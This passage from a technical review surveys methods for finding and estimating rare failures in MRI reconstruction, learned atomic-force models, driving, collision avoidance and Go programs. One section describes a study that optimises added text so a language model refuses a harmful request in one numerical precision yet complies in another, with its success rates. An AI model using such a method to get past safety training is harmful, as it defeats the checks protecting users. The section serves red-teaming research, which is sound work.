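Antun and colleagues left open how often damaging perturbations occur in practice. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, argue that they are not rare. The kernel of A is the set of image changes that the measurements don't register at all. Suppose two images x and x′ differ by a detail that lies close to the kernel, and a network reconstructs both with an error of at most η. The two outputs are then at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at least

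(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / ‖A(x − x′)‖.

If the detail has size 1 in the image but only 0.001 in the measurements, and η is 0.1, the constant is at least 800 for every architecture. Noise that resembles the detail's small effect on the measurements can make the network add the detail to an image that lacks it, or remove it from one that has it.

Perturbations close to a damaging one are usually damaging too. Gottschling and colleagues show that the set of damaging perturbations contains whole balls, so random noise has a positive probability of landing in one. This makes damaging perturbations "not rare" only in a weak sense, because in thousands of dimensions that probability can be far too small to matter.

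Their experiment with Deep MRI is stronger evidence. They added 100 random Gaussian noise vectors to an image, one at a time, and picked by eye the one that gave the worst artefact. They repeated this with 20 new vectors and then with a single one. The network introduced a false dark area in these reconstructions, without any use of gradients. Such artefacts are very unlikely to be one-in-a-million events for that image and noise level, but one image and a selection by eye aren't enough to estimate a rate.

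### The dispute over classical methods

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, objected that Antun and colleagues had searched for perturbations only against networks. Genzel and colleagues ran the search against more than 25 networks and against total-variation minimisation, a classical method whose steps they wrote out so that they could compute gradients through them. In every scenario, some networks were at least as robust as the classical method. The networks and the classical method were both more sensitive to searched perturbations than to random noise.

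Genzel and colleagues suspected that the earlier networks were unstable because their training data had contained no noise. Adding Gaussian noise to the training measurements stabilised their own networks. But missing noise can't be the whole explanation, because Antun and colleagues state that AUTOMAP's training data did include noise. The kernel argument doesn't rule out stable networks, since it applies only where a network accurately reconstructs details that barely affect the measurements.

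Later work did not settle which approach is more robust. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021) found that trained and untrained methods were both sensitive to small searched perturbations. *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2022) showed that the answer can depend on how the damage is measured. Genzel and colleagues had used the total error, the square root of the sum of squared pixel errors. In an image of 320 by 320 pixels, a false spot of nine pixels, each wrong by 1, has a total error of 3, about the same as an unnoticeable error of 0.009 in every pixel. Alaifari and colleagues instead searched for large errors in single pixels. Their attack produced severe local artefacts in total-variation reconstructions but was less effective against networks.

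In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (2022), Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues aimed their search at the regions that matter for diagnosis. They found noise and rotations that could remove relevant information from the output of two types of network, UNet and E2E-VarNet. A review, *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), found no conclusive evidence that learned methods are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than classical ones.

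Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, also describe the question as unresolved. They attacked UNet and E2E-VarNet with a 150-step search for input changes that would draw a short white line into the reconstruction and leave the rest unchanged. Each measurement could change by at most 10⁻⁶. The perturbed inputs were practically identical to the originals, with an average structural similarity of about 1.00 (1 means identical). For brain images, the average similarity between the reconstructions before and after the attack was 0.68 with UNet and 0.98 with E2E-VarNet.

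A short line should barely affect similarity measured over a whole image, so UNet's low figure suggests that the attack often damaged much more than the target area. Buğday and colleagues also report that standard image-quality scores couldn't distinguish reliable reconstructions from ones with false details. They conclude that noise alone can easily produce such details, but a search for the worst perturbation doesn't show this.

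The latest theoretical work, *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026), derives limits that apply to any reconstruction method. It considers the set of all realistic images that fit a given measurement and gives algorithms for estimating the size of this set. If two of these images are a distance D apart, any single reconstruction must be at least D/2 from one of them. The paper proves that a method whose outputs are realistic and fit the measurements can't add false details above a certain size. It also proves that a method that is too stable must add small ones, so reducing sensitivity doesn't remove all errors.

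Iagaru and colleagues also cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a learned reconstruction method, in which nobody searched for failures. Of the accelerated scans, 94.5% had good or fair quality, but 84.8% contained newly introduced artefacts. This makes false details a practical concern, though it doesn't show that small changes in the measurements caused them.

### Learned models of atomic forces

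A simulation of a molecule or material computes the force on every atom at every time step. These forces usually come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that can take hours for one arrangement of atoms. A learned interatomic potential is a network that predicts the energy E of an arrangement in milliseconds. The force on an atom is −∂E/∂r, where r is the atom's position.

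These potentials can have very small errors on test arrangements and still give unstable simulations, as Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks*. The simulation moves the atoms according to the predicted forces, then recomputes the forces at the new positions. An error can so move the atoms into arrangements unlike those in the training data, where the next error is likely to be larger.

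Running long simulations until something goes wrong is a slow way to find such arrangements. Random displacement of the atoms is quick, but it tends to push them into each other and produce energies that no realistic simulation would reach. Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, use gradient search instead. They train several networks on the same task and take the variance of their force predictions, σ², as a measure of uncertainty. The search then maximises

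p · σ², with p proportional to e^(−E/kT),

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The factor p is the approximate probability of an arrangement with energy E in a real material. Raising the energy by kT divides p by about 2.7, so the search accepts the higher energy only if the variance grows by more than that factor. After each search, DFT or another reference method computes the true forces, and the networks train on the new data.

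Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues compared this with random displacement on a simple landscape with two valleys, where the initial data came from only one. Over more than 100 independent runs, random displacement left a median error two to three times as large, even though it collected more data. The median energy of its samples was also ten times as high.

The search depends on the networks for both σ² and the energy in p. If the networks all predict the same wrong force, σ² is small and the search moves elsewhere. The energy may also be wrong far from the training data.

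Cezar and colleagues address a related problem, which is that the networks' disagreement usually underestimates their actual error. Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Geometry Optimization (CAGO), first fits the formula

σ_cal = a · σ^b

to known errors. It then searches for arrangements where the calibrated uncertainty σ_cal equals a chosen target instead of its maximum. The intention is to find arrangements that are hard enough to be useful but still within the range where the error estimate works. In tests on liquid water, the actual errors were close to the target with calibration and about twice the target without it. The calibration was reliable up to about 200 meV/Å (a unit of force). Roughly ten networks were necessary for a good calibration, but a few were enough for the search itself.

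Cezar and colleagues started from a single arrangement of water molecules and alternated between search and training. Allegro networks all gave stable simulations after about 80 training arrangements. DeePMD, an older type of network, needed about 220 with a target of 200 meV/Å and about 350 with a target of 100 meV/Å. With these training sets, all simulations remained stable for two nanoseconds. In an earlier study with 10,000 training arrangements, simulations remained stable for an average of only about a quarter of a nanosecond, but that study used a different reference model for water, so the comparison is rough.

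### Failures outside a benchmark's questions

A potential can also score well because the benchmark doesn't measure the quantity it gets wrong. *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) uses agents based on a large language model to look for such cases. The agents read a potential's benchmark results, propose physical explanations for possible failures and test them with simulations that need little compute. They flag results that violate physical constraints or differ from those of other potentials. A human expert then decides whether the failure is real, using DFT if necessary.

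In one case, the potential MACE-MPA-0 reproduced the binding energy of carbon monoxide on a copper surface to within 0.04 eV of experiment, its best result on the benchmark. The benchmark checks the energy of the bound molecule but not the energies along its path away from the surface. There, MACE-MPA-0 predicted a barrier of 0.208 eV above the energy of the free molecule. DFT gave only 0.022 eV at the same positions, and none of the comparison potentials showed a barrier. By the usual exponential rule for reaction rates, the extra 0.186 eV would slow the molecule's release about 1,300-fold at room temperature. Of the eight investigations the agents launched, one led to this finding and another to a minor one.

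In another case, the agents noticed that 5 of 36 benchmark systems had large errors, and that all five combined nickel or cobalt with an oxygen-containing molecule. They suspected that the training data mixed two incompatible variants of DFT, and predicted which other combinations of metals and molecules would fail. Among 112 combinations, the potential gave a suspicious energy for 27 of the 40 they predicted would fail and for none of the other 72. Other researchers had already reported this problem, and Okuno and colleagues can't rule out that the language model had seen their reports in training. The failure is also systematic rather than a case of high sensitivity. Neither case compares the search with random testing, so they show that the search can find real defects but not how much faster it is than random testing.

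Targeted search does little to make failures easier to detect when most inputs fail, but it can find failures that other methods miss. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Materials*, compared ways of choosing chemical compositions on which the potential CHGNet fails. A random composition failed 93.2% of the time, so 200 random tests should give about 186 failures. Because failures were so easy to find, they compared the methods mainly by how many different failing compositions each found. Random sampling found 123, and a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly, found 138. Searches by language models found only 5 to 29 each. But they concentrated on heavy elements, and together they found 36 misjudged materials that no other method had found.

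Part of the study also used artificial structures whose atoms were placed to avoid symmetry. Failure rates on those structures are weak evidence of failure rates in ordinary simulations.

Basu and Chakraborty also shifted atoms slightly in 200 materials and measured how much CHGNet's predictions changed. These changes had almost no correlation with failure (0.039), so CHGNet could be consistently wrong about a material. They describe this sensitivity as the kind of uncertainty CAGO uses, but CAGO relies on disagreement between separately trained networks, which they did not test here.

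### Disagreement between models

Searching for wrong answers normally requires knowing the right ones. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) avoided this requirement by comparing several networks trained for the same task. If one network steers a car left and the others steer right when only one direction is correct, at least one of them is wrong.

Their search starts from an input on which the networks agree, such as a picture that all of them classify as a car. It then follows a gradient to raise the probability of "car" in one network and lower it in another, within limits that keep the picture realistic. The objective also rewards activating neurons that earlier tests left inactive, so that the search doesn't keep finding the same fault. In 15 networks for tasks such as driving and malware detection, Pei and colleagues found thousands of disagreements, on average one per second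 on a laptop. One driving network correctly turned left on an image but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version of it.

Such a search can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share, and shared mistakes may be common. By Basu and Chakraborty's counts, the potential MACE also failed on 1,335 of the 1,553 artificial structures on which CHGNet failed, although they describe the failures of different potentials as largely disjoint. Comparing only pass-or-fail results would have missed these shared failures, but the sizes of the predicted forces were almost uncorrelated, so comparing the forces could still have flagged many of them.

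### Disagreement between numerical precisions

The two systems can be the same network in different number formats. Yuan and colleagues found that even within one format, rounding differences caused by the batch size or the hardware can change a language model's answers to ordinary questions. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for a more serious effect, where a model refuses a harmful request in one format and complies in another.

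They ran two copies of each model with the same weights, one in BF16 and one in FP16, and always took the most probable token. For each of 50 harmful requests, the search edited text added to the request. Its objective rewarded refusal in BF16 and compliance in FP16. At each step, the search used gradients from both copies to find possible replacement tokens, tested a batch of candidate texts, and kept the best. The combined objective keeps the search near the boundary between refusing and complying, where a rounding difference can determine the outcome.

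The table shows the share of requests for which each method found such a disagreement within 200 steps.

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2% | 0% |
| Fuzzing (automated random edits) | 8% | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 8% | 0% |
| Gradient search on the FP16 copy alone | 50% | 8% |
| Gradient search on both copies | 72% | 68% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the genetic algorithm's poor result to a flat landscape. Almost every text makes both copies behave alike, so the algorithm has no partial successes to build on. But the probabilities behind the answers change gradually, and the gradient search can use them. The search still compares hundreds of candidates at each step, and successful searches on Vicuna averaged 45 steps, or more than 10,000 candidates.

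The search succeeded within 500 steps for 68% to 96% of requests, depending on the model. It succeeded for 98% to 100% between 16-bit and 8-bit integer formats, which differ more. When Wang and colleagues ran both copies in the same format as a control, the outputs were identical to the last bit, so the disagreements came from the change of format.

These percentages measure how often the search succeeds, not how often users would encounter a disagreement. Wang and colleagues write that more than two thirds of harmful requests can get past a model's safety training "solely by changing inference precision", but in their experiments the requests also needed text that the search had optimised for this purpose.

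## Searching for sequences of events that lead to rare states

Some failures happen only after a particular series of events. Two aircraft may come dangerously close only if both pilots turn and climb at particular moments, and a Go program may lose only after its opponent has spent many moves preparing a position. Random simulation rarely produces such a series because the probabilities multiply. If a failure requires ten independent events that each have a 1 in 10 chance, it occurs on average once in ten billion runs. Testers therefore have to search over sequences, often without gradients, because many simulators don't provide them.

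Reinforcement learning suits this task because it can train a search agent to choose a whole series of actions. The tester can freeze the system and train an opponent that is rewarded for beating it. In adaptive stress testing, the agent instead controls random disturbances, such as wind or other pilots' manoeuvres, and gets more reward for probable disturbances than for improbable ones. Neither method requires the system to be chaotic.

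### Rewarding the most probable failures

Almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment, so a search that is rewarded only for crashes may keep returning such cases. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, instead look for the most probable path to a failure. At each step t, the simulator is in a state sₜ, the agent picks a disturbance xₜ, and a model gives the probability density p(xₜ | sₜ) of that disturbance. The aim is to maximise

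p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_(T−1) | s_(T−1))

over all paths that end in a failure at step T. The agent's reward has three cases:

- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to a failure
- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every earlier step

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so among paths that end in a failure, the one with the highest total reward is also the most probable. The miss distance gives the agent something to improve before it has found any failure.

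The log-probability term penalizes extreme disturbances. Suppose wind gusts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a failure requires gusts that add up to 10 over ten steps. Apart from a constant, a gust of size x adds −x²/2 to the reward. One gust of 10 lowers the reward by 50, whereas ten gusts of 1 lower it by 5 in total. The difference of 45 means that the second path is e⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, times as probable. The agent therefore learns to combine ordinary gusts instead of producing a single extreme one.

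The reward adds log-probabilities to a distance, so the scale of the distance matters. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) gives zero as the usual value of R_E, the reward for reaching a failure. Then a harmless path with a log-density of −10 and a miss distance of 20 scores −30, which is higher than the −40 scored by a failure with a log-density of −40. The tester has to scale the miss distance d so that every failure scores higher than every near miss. The failures are also only as realistic as the disturbance model.

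### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or level off. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search agent controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. Pilots always obeyed instructions, starting five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one.

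The agent used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices by simulating many runs. It simulates more runs on branches that have done well or that it has rarely tried. ACAS X was a compiled program whose internal state the agent couldn't access, so the agent chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same encounter.

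The search found a near-collision from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. The agent chose the pilots' manoeuvres and the starting positions were already likely to lead to a conflict, so these figures are not failure rates. For two aircraft, random simulation with the same computing time and the same kind of starting positions found no near-collisions, though random simulation can find them if it varies the starting position and runs for long enough. In a separate set of about 6 million simulated encounters, the estimated probability of a near-collision with a later version of ACAS X was about 1.7 in 10,000.

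In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to the first instruction, so that pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In several encounters with three aircraft, all three were told to climb at the same rate and so gained no vertical separation, a problem the developers already knew about. Other failures required a pilot to accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider these even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator left out the earlier traffic alerts that make pilots more careful.

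They also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, by running two simulators in parallel and rewarding the agent when one system failed and the other didn't. Of 27,000 paths from 2,700 starting positions, 28 led to a near-collision only with ACAS X. In the reverse search, 39 led to a near-collision only with TCAS. Paths from the same starting position tend to be similar, so the number of starting positions is more informative. The 28 paths came from 10 starting positions, and the 39 came from 22.

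One TCAS failure may be a case of high sensitivity. TCAS instructed the aircraft to cross in altitude, then reversed the instruction shortly before they crossed. The first instruction would probably have worked if TCAS had not reversed it. Lee and colleagues suspect that the encounter was close to a decision boundary.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the method to driving. It reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found likelier failures than tree search and did so more efficiently. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ship systems whose internal workings the tester can't see.

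### An opponent trained to beat one Go program

In a game, an opponent may choose any legal move, however improbable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023; first version 2022) trained such an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones on a board, and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The number of visits is roughly how many positions the search examines per move.

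The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. It had gray-box access to KataGo, the victim, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the weights or compute gradients. KataGo's weights didn't change throughout.

The adversary started with random weights, played full games against the victim and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early version of KataGo and switched to a later one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the latest version without search, they gradually increased the victim's search to up to 131,072 visits.

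The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When Wang and colleagues prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

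They trained a second adversary against this protected version, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. The table gives this adversary's win rates when it used 600 visits.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected against early passing | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Protected against early passing | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
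| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The paper estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary plays badly and loses to human amateurs.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, then surrounding and capturing the whole group. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the capture. In some games it fluctuates before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimate changes much more slowly and is less confident.

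### A blind spot with a sensitive edge

The weakness is mainly a steady blind spot. KataGo's estimate responds too little to a feature that decides the game, and it stays wrong for most of the game even though the position changes with every move. If the failure were confined to a few finely balanced positions, slight variations would usually break the attack, but the attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs.

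High sensitivity appears at the end of the blind spot, when a single stone can change the estimate from a near-certain win to a probable loss. This change is a correction, because the group really is lost.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity in two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one with the ring broken. The activity was fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Training KataGo against the attack later changed the same channels in a similar way. Some part of the network therefore responds to the ring, but the comparison doesn't prove that these channels cause the misjudgement.

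### Attempts to defend Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. A version from May 2023 won all 50 games against the original adversary with only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this version, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

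Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the developer's, which by then included more positions. The second was nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

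| Defended program | New attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% |
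| Nine rounds of training | Ring with many exposed stones | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents it from recapturing. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, suspects that attacks like this one work by delaying the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to detect. That would also be a blind spot, but nobody has tested this explanation.

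The defences made attacks harder. The attack with many exposed stones almost stopped working at 4,096 visits, a setting at which the original adversary had beaten undefended KataGo 97% of the time. FAR.AI, the institute that led the study, reports in its own version of *Beyond the Board* that the 65% in the table fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. But new attacks still took much less compute than training the defended programs. The gift attack took 6% of the victim's training compute, and the two attacks on the program with nine rounds of training took 26% and less than 5%.

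Defending against known attacks was much easier than defending against new ones. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries almost every time, but new variations on the ring still worked, even though they look nearly the same to a person. Since the vision transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its misjudgements.

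More recently, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024, revised 2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers, which lowered the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. This is encouraging, but the figures come from 24 games that Wang and colleagues had provided, rather than from an adversary trained against the new network. Given how the earlier defences failed, the figures can't show that the combined network would resist a new attack.

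In the nine-round defence, finding attacks also took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Searches that need less compute could supply more varied attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which looks directly for situations where agents do badly. It needs neither gradients nor a trained opponent.

### Predicting failures from weaker versions

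A search agent can use miss distances and win rates to judge whether it is getting closer to a failure. Sometimes, though, it can only observe whether the system failed, and a good system almost never fails. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) examines this problem in a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. The trained agent fell in about one of 110,000 episodes, or runs. A tester who picked starting postures at random would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the agent's entire training took.

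Earlier versions of the agent had fallen far more often, and these falls were already recorded during training. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on this record to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To test the final agent, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The search covers only starting conditions, because the agent and the simulator produce the rest of the sequence.

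They did the same for a simulated racing car, where the starting condition was the shape of the track and a failure was hitting a wall. The table gives medians over five agents per task.

| Task | Episodes to first failure, random | With the predictor | Reduction in episodes | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold | 27-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold | 61-fold |

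The saving in time is smaller because it includes training the predictor. For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training, compared with 77 hours of random testing. (The predictor can also speed up estimates of the failure rate, but these need a correction because the tests no longer follow the original distribution.)

The method assumes that weaker and stronger versions fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability of the form

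f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where g is the difficulty of the starting condition x and h is the weakness of version θ. A version that fails 1,000 times as often provides examples for learning g 1,000 times as fast. The search only needs to rank starting conditions, so an error in h does no harm. If the final version has a new kind of failure that no earlier version had, however, the predictor has no examples of it.

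Rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training was less reliable. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and for one of the five agents none of the old failures recurred. That agent had apparently learned to handle those postures but not all similar ones.

The Go experiments suggest that the assumption holds better for versions close together in training. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the latest KataGo also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. An attack on that earlier version worked poorly against both later ones. A tester who relied only on very early versions could have missed the final program's weakness.

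Some recent methods correct the predictor during testing. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) retrains it when there are many new results and only reweights its predictions when there are few, but a poor initial predictor can still slow the search. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines results from a substitute system with a limited number of tests on the real target. In driving and robotics tasks, this method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. That result isn't directly comparable with the 3,100-fold saving, because the possible gain depends on how rare failures are.

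When earlier failures give no useful guidance, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends starting with the most difficult tasks and, if these reveal nothing, spreading the tests evenly over the possible inputs. Even spacing helps if failures form connected regions, because a test right next to one the agent passed is then unlikely to find a failure.

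## Sampling methods that estimate the probability of rare failures

Finding a failure proves that a system can fail but does not show how often it will. Even the most probable single failure may account for little of the total probability of failure. Suppose one failing text has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and a million others have a probability of 10⁻¹² each. A search for the most probable failure returns the first text, although the others together are 100 times as probable. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (Cohen, 2026) shows that, for sequences of independent symbols, quick discovery and accurate estimation can call for different sampling distributions.

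Direct sampling takes too many runs to measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing from a distribution in which failures are common and correcting for the change. Splitting divides the path to a failure into steps that are each fairly likely.

### Importance sampling

Let p(y) be the probability of a case y, and let Φ(y) be 1 if the case is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure probability is μ = Σ p(y)Φ(y), summed over all cases. Multiplying and dividing each term by the probability q(y) of the same case under another distribution gives

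μ = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · Φ(y).

The right-hand side is an average under q, which is called the proposal. The tester can therefore draw N cases from q and compute

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(yᵢ)Φ(yᵢ), with the weight w(y) = p(y)/q(y).

If the proposal distribution q makes a failure 1,000 times as common as it is under the original distribution p, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

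Importance sampling can estimate how often the slope of the steep sigmoid f(x) = sigmoid(1000(x − 4)) exceeds 1. When x follows a standard normal distribution, this probability is about 1.85 in a million. If the samples instead come from a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1, about 55 of 10,000 fall in the steep band. Each of these is weighted by e^(8 − 4x), which is about 0.000335 at x = 4, so the estimate is about 55/10,000 × 0.000335, or 1.85 × 10⁻⁶. Its relative standard error is about 13%, and direct sampling would need about 30 million samples for the same precision.

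Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts. In relative terms it is

Var(μ̂)/μ² = (1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the share of proposal samples that fail. The quantity χ² is the variance of the weights among failures, divided by the square of their mean. A good proposal makes failures common and raises the probability of all of them by about the same factor. The ideal one draws only failures, in their original proportions. Every weight then equals μ, and a single sample gives the exact answer, but constructing this proposal requires knowing μ already.

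### Failures that the proposal misses

Now suppose the function has a second steep band at x = −4. The true probability doubles to about 3.7 in a million, but a proposal centred on 4 lands in the second band only about once in 1.4 × 10¹⁶ samples. The estimate is still correct on average because that one sample would have a weight of about 26 billion. In practice, the tester again gets 1.85 in a million, half the true value, with the same apparent error of 13%.

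The usual diagnostic doesn't help. The effective sample size, as a fraction of the number of samples, is

(Σ wᵢ)² / (N Σ wᵢ²),

which is 1 if all weights are equal and falls as they become uneven. Among the samples in the first band the weights differ by at most 6%, so the fraction is practically 1. Yang and colleagues warn that observed weights can't certify that the proposal covers failures nobody has observed.

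Drawing a tenth of the samples from the original distribution would cap every weight at 10, but 10,000 samples would then have only about a 0.2% chance of hitting the second band.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem on language models in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They set up two proposal-based methods, Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk, to estimate how often a small model writes a story with a toxicity score of at least 5. They then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples, so that the event included stories the proposals hadn't targeted.

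| Toxicity threshold | Direct sampling | Twisted SMC | LMTailRisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.53 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4.5 | 6.58 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.53 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.79 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ |

At a threshold of 3, both estimates are about 60% too low. Chance can't explain the gap, because the direct figure comes from roughly 300 toxic stories among a million. The shortfall of 16% to 20% at a threshold of 4.5 is less certain, because the direct figure there comes from only about 70 stories.

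### Splitting

Splitting needs a score s that rises as a case gets closer to failure. The tester sets levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where reaching the last level is the failure. A case can't reach a level without reaching all the lower ones, so

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

The procedure estimates these factors one at a time:

1. Draw N random cases and record the share that reaches the first level.
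2. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are N cases again.
3. Change each copy by small random steps, chosen to preserve the original distribution, and reject any step that takes it below the level.
4. Record the share that reaches the next level, and repeat until the last one.

The tester estimates the probability of failure by multiplying the recorded shares of cases that got from each level to the next. In adaptive splitting, the tester sets each level from the current scores, for example so that a tenth of the cases reach it, instead of fixing the levels beforehand.

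Take a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹, nine levels with a conditional probability of 0.1 each, and 1,000 samples per level. The relative variance of one estimated factor is

(1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009.

When independent factors are multiplied, their relative variances approximately add, provided they are small. The total for the nine factors is 9 × 0.009 = 0.081, which gives a relative standard error of √0.081, or about 28%. Direct sampling with N samples has a relative variance of about 1/(μN), where μ is the failure probability. Reaching 0.081 that way takes 1/(10⁻⁹ × 0.081), or about 12 billion samples, compared with 9,000 for splitting.

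The error depends on the size of the steps. Three levels of 0.001 with 3,000 samples each also use 9,000 samples, but the relative error is about 100%.

The figure of 28% is an ideal, calculated as if the samples at each level were independent draws from the correct conditional distribution and the levels were independent of one another. Copies of the same survivor start out identical and become independent only after enough random steps. If the samples at each later level were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the error would be about 85%. Taking 20 steps per copy also raises the number of system evaluations from 9,000 to about 161,000, which is still far fewer than 12 billion.

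Splitting can also miss failures. If the score is flat outside the failing region, there are no intermediate levels to guide the search. If there are two failing regions and all the early survivors lie near one of them, the random steps may never reach the other.

### Sensitivity as the event

Neither method requires the event to be an error. The steep band of the sigmoid is an event defined by sensitivity alone, since a case counts if the slope exceeds 1. For a system with many inputs and outputs, the tester can choose a threshold τ, such as 100 times the median sensitivity, and set

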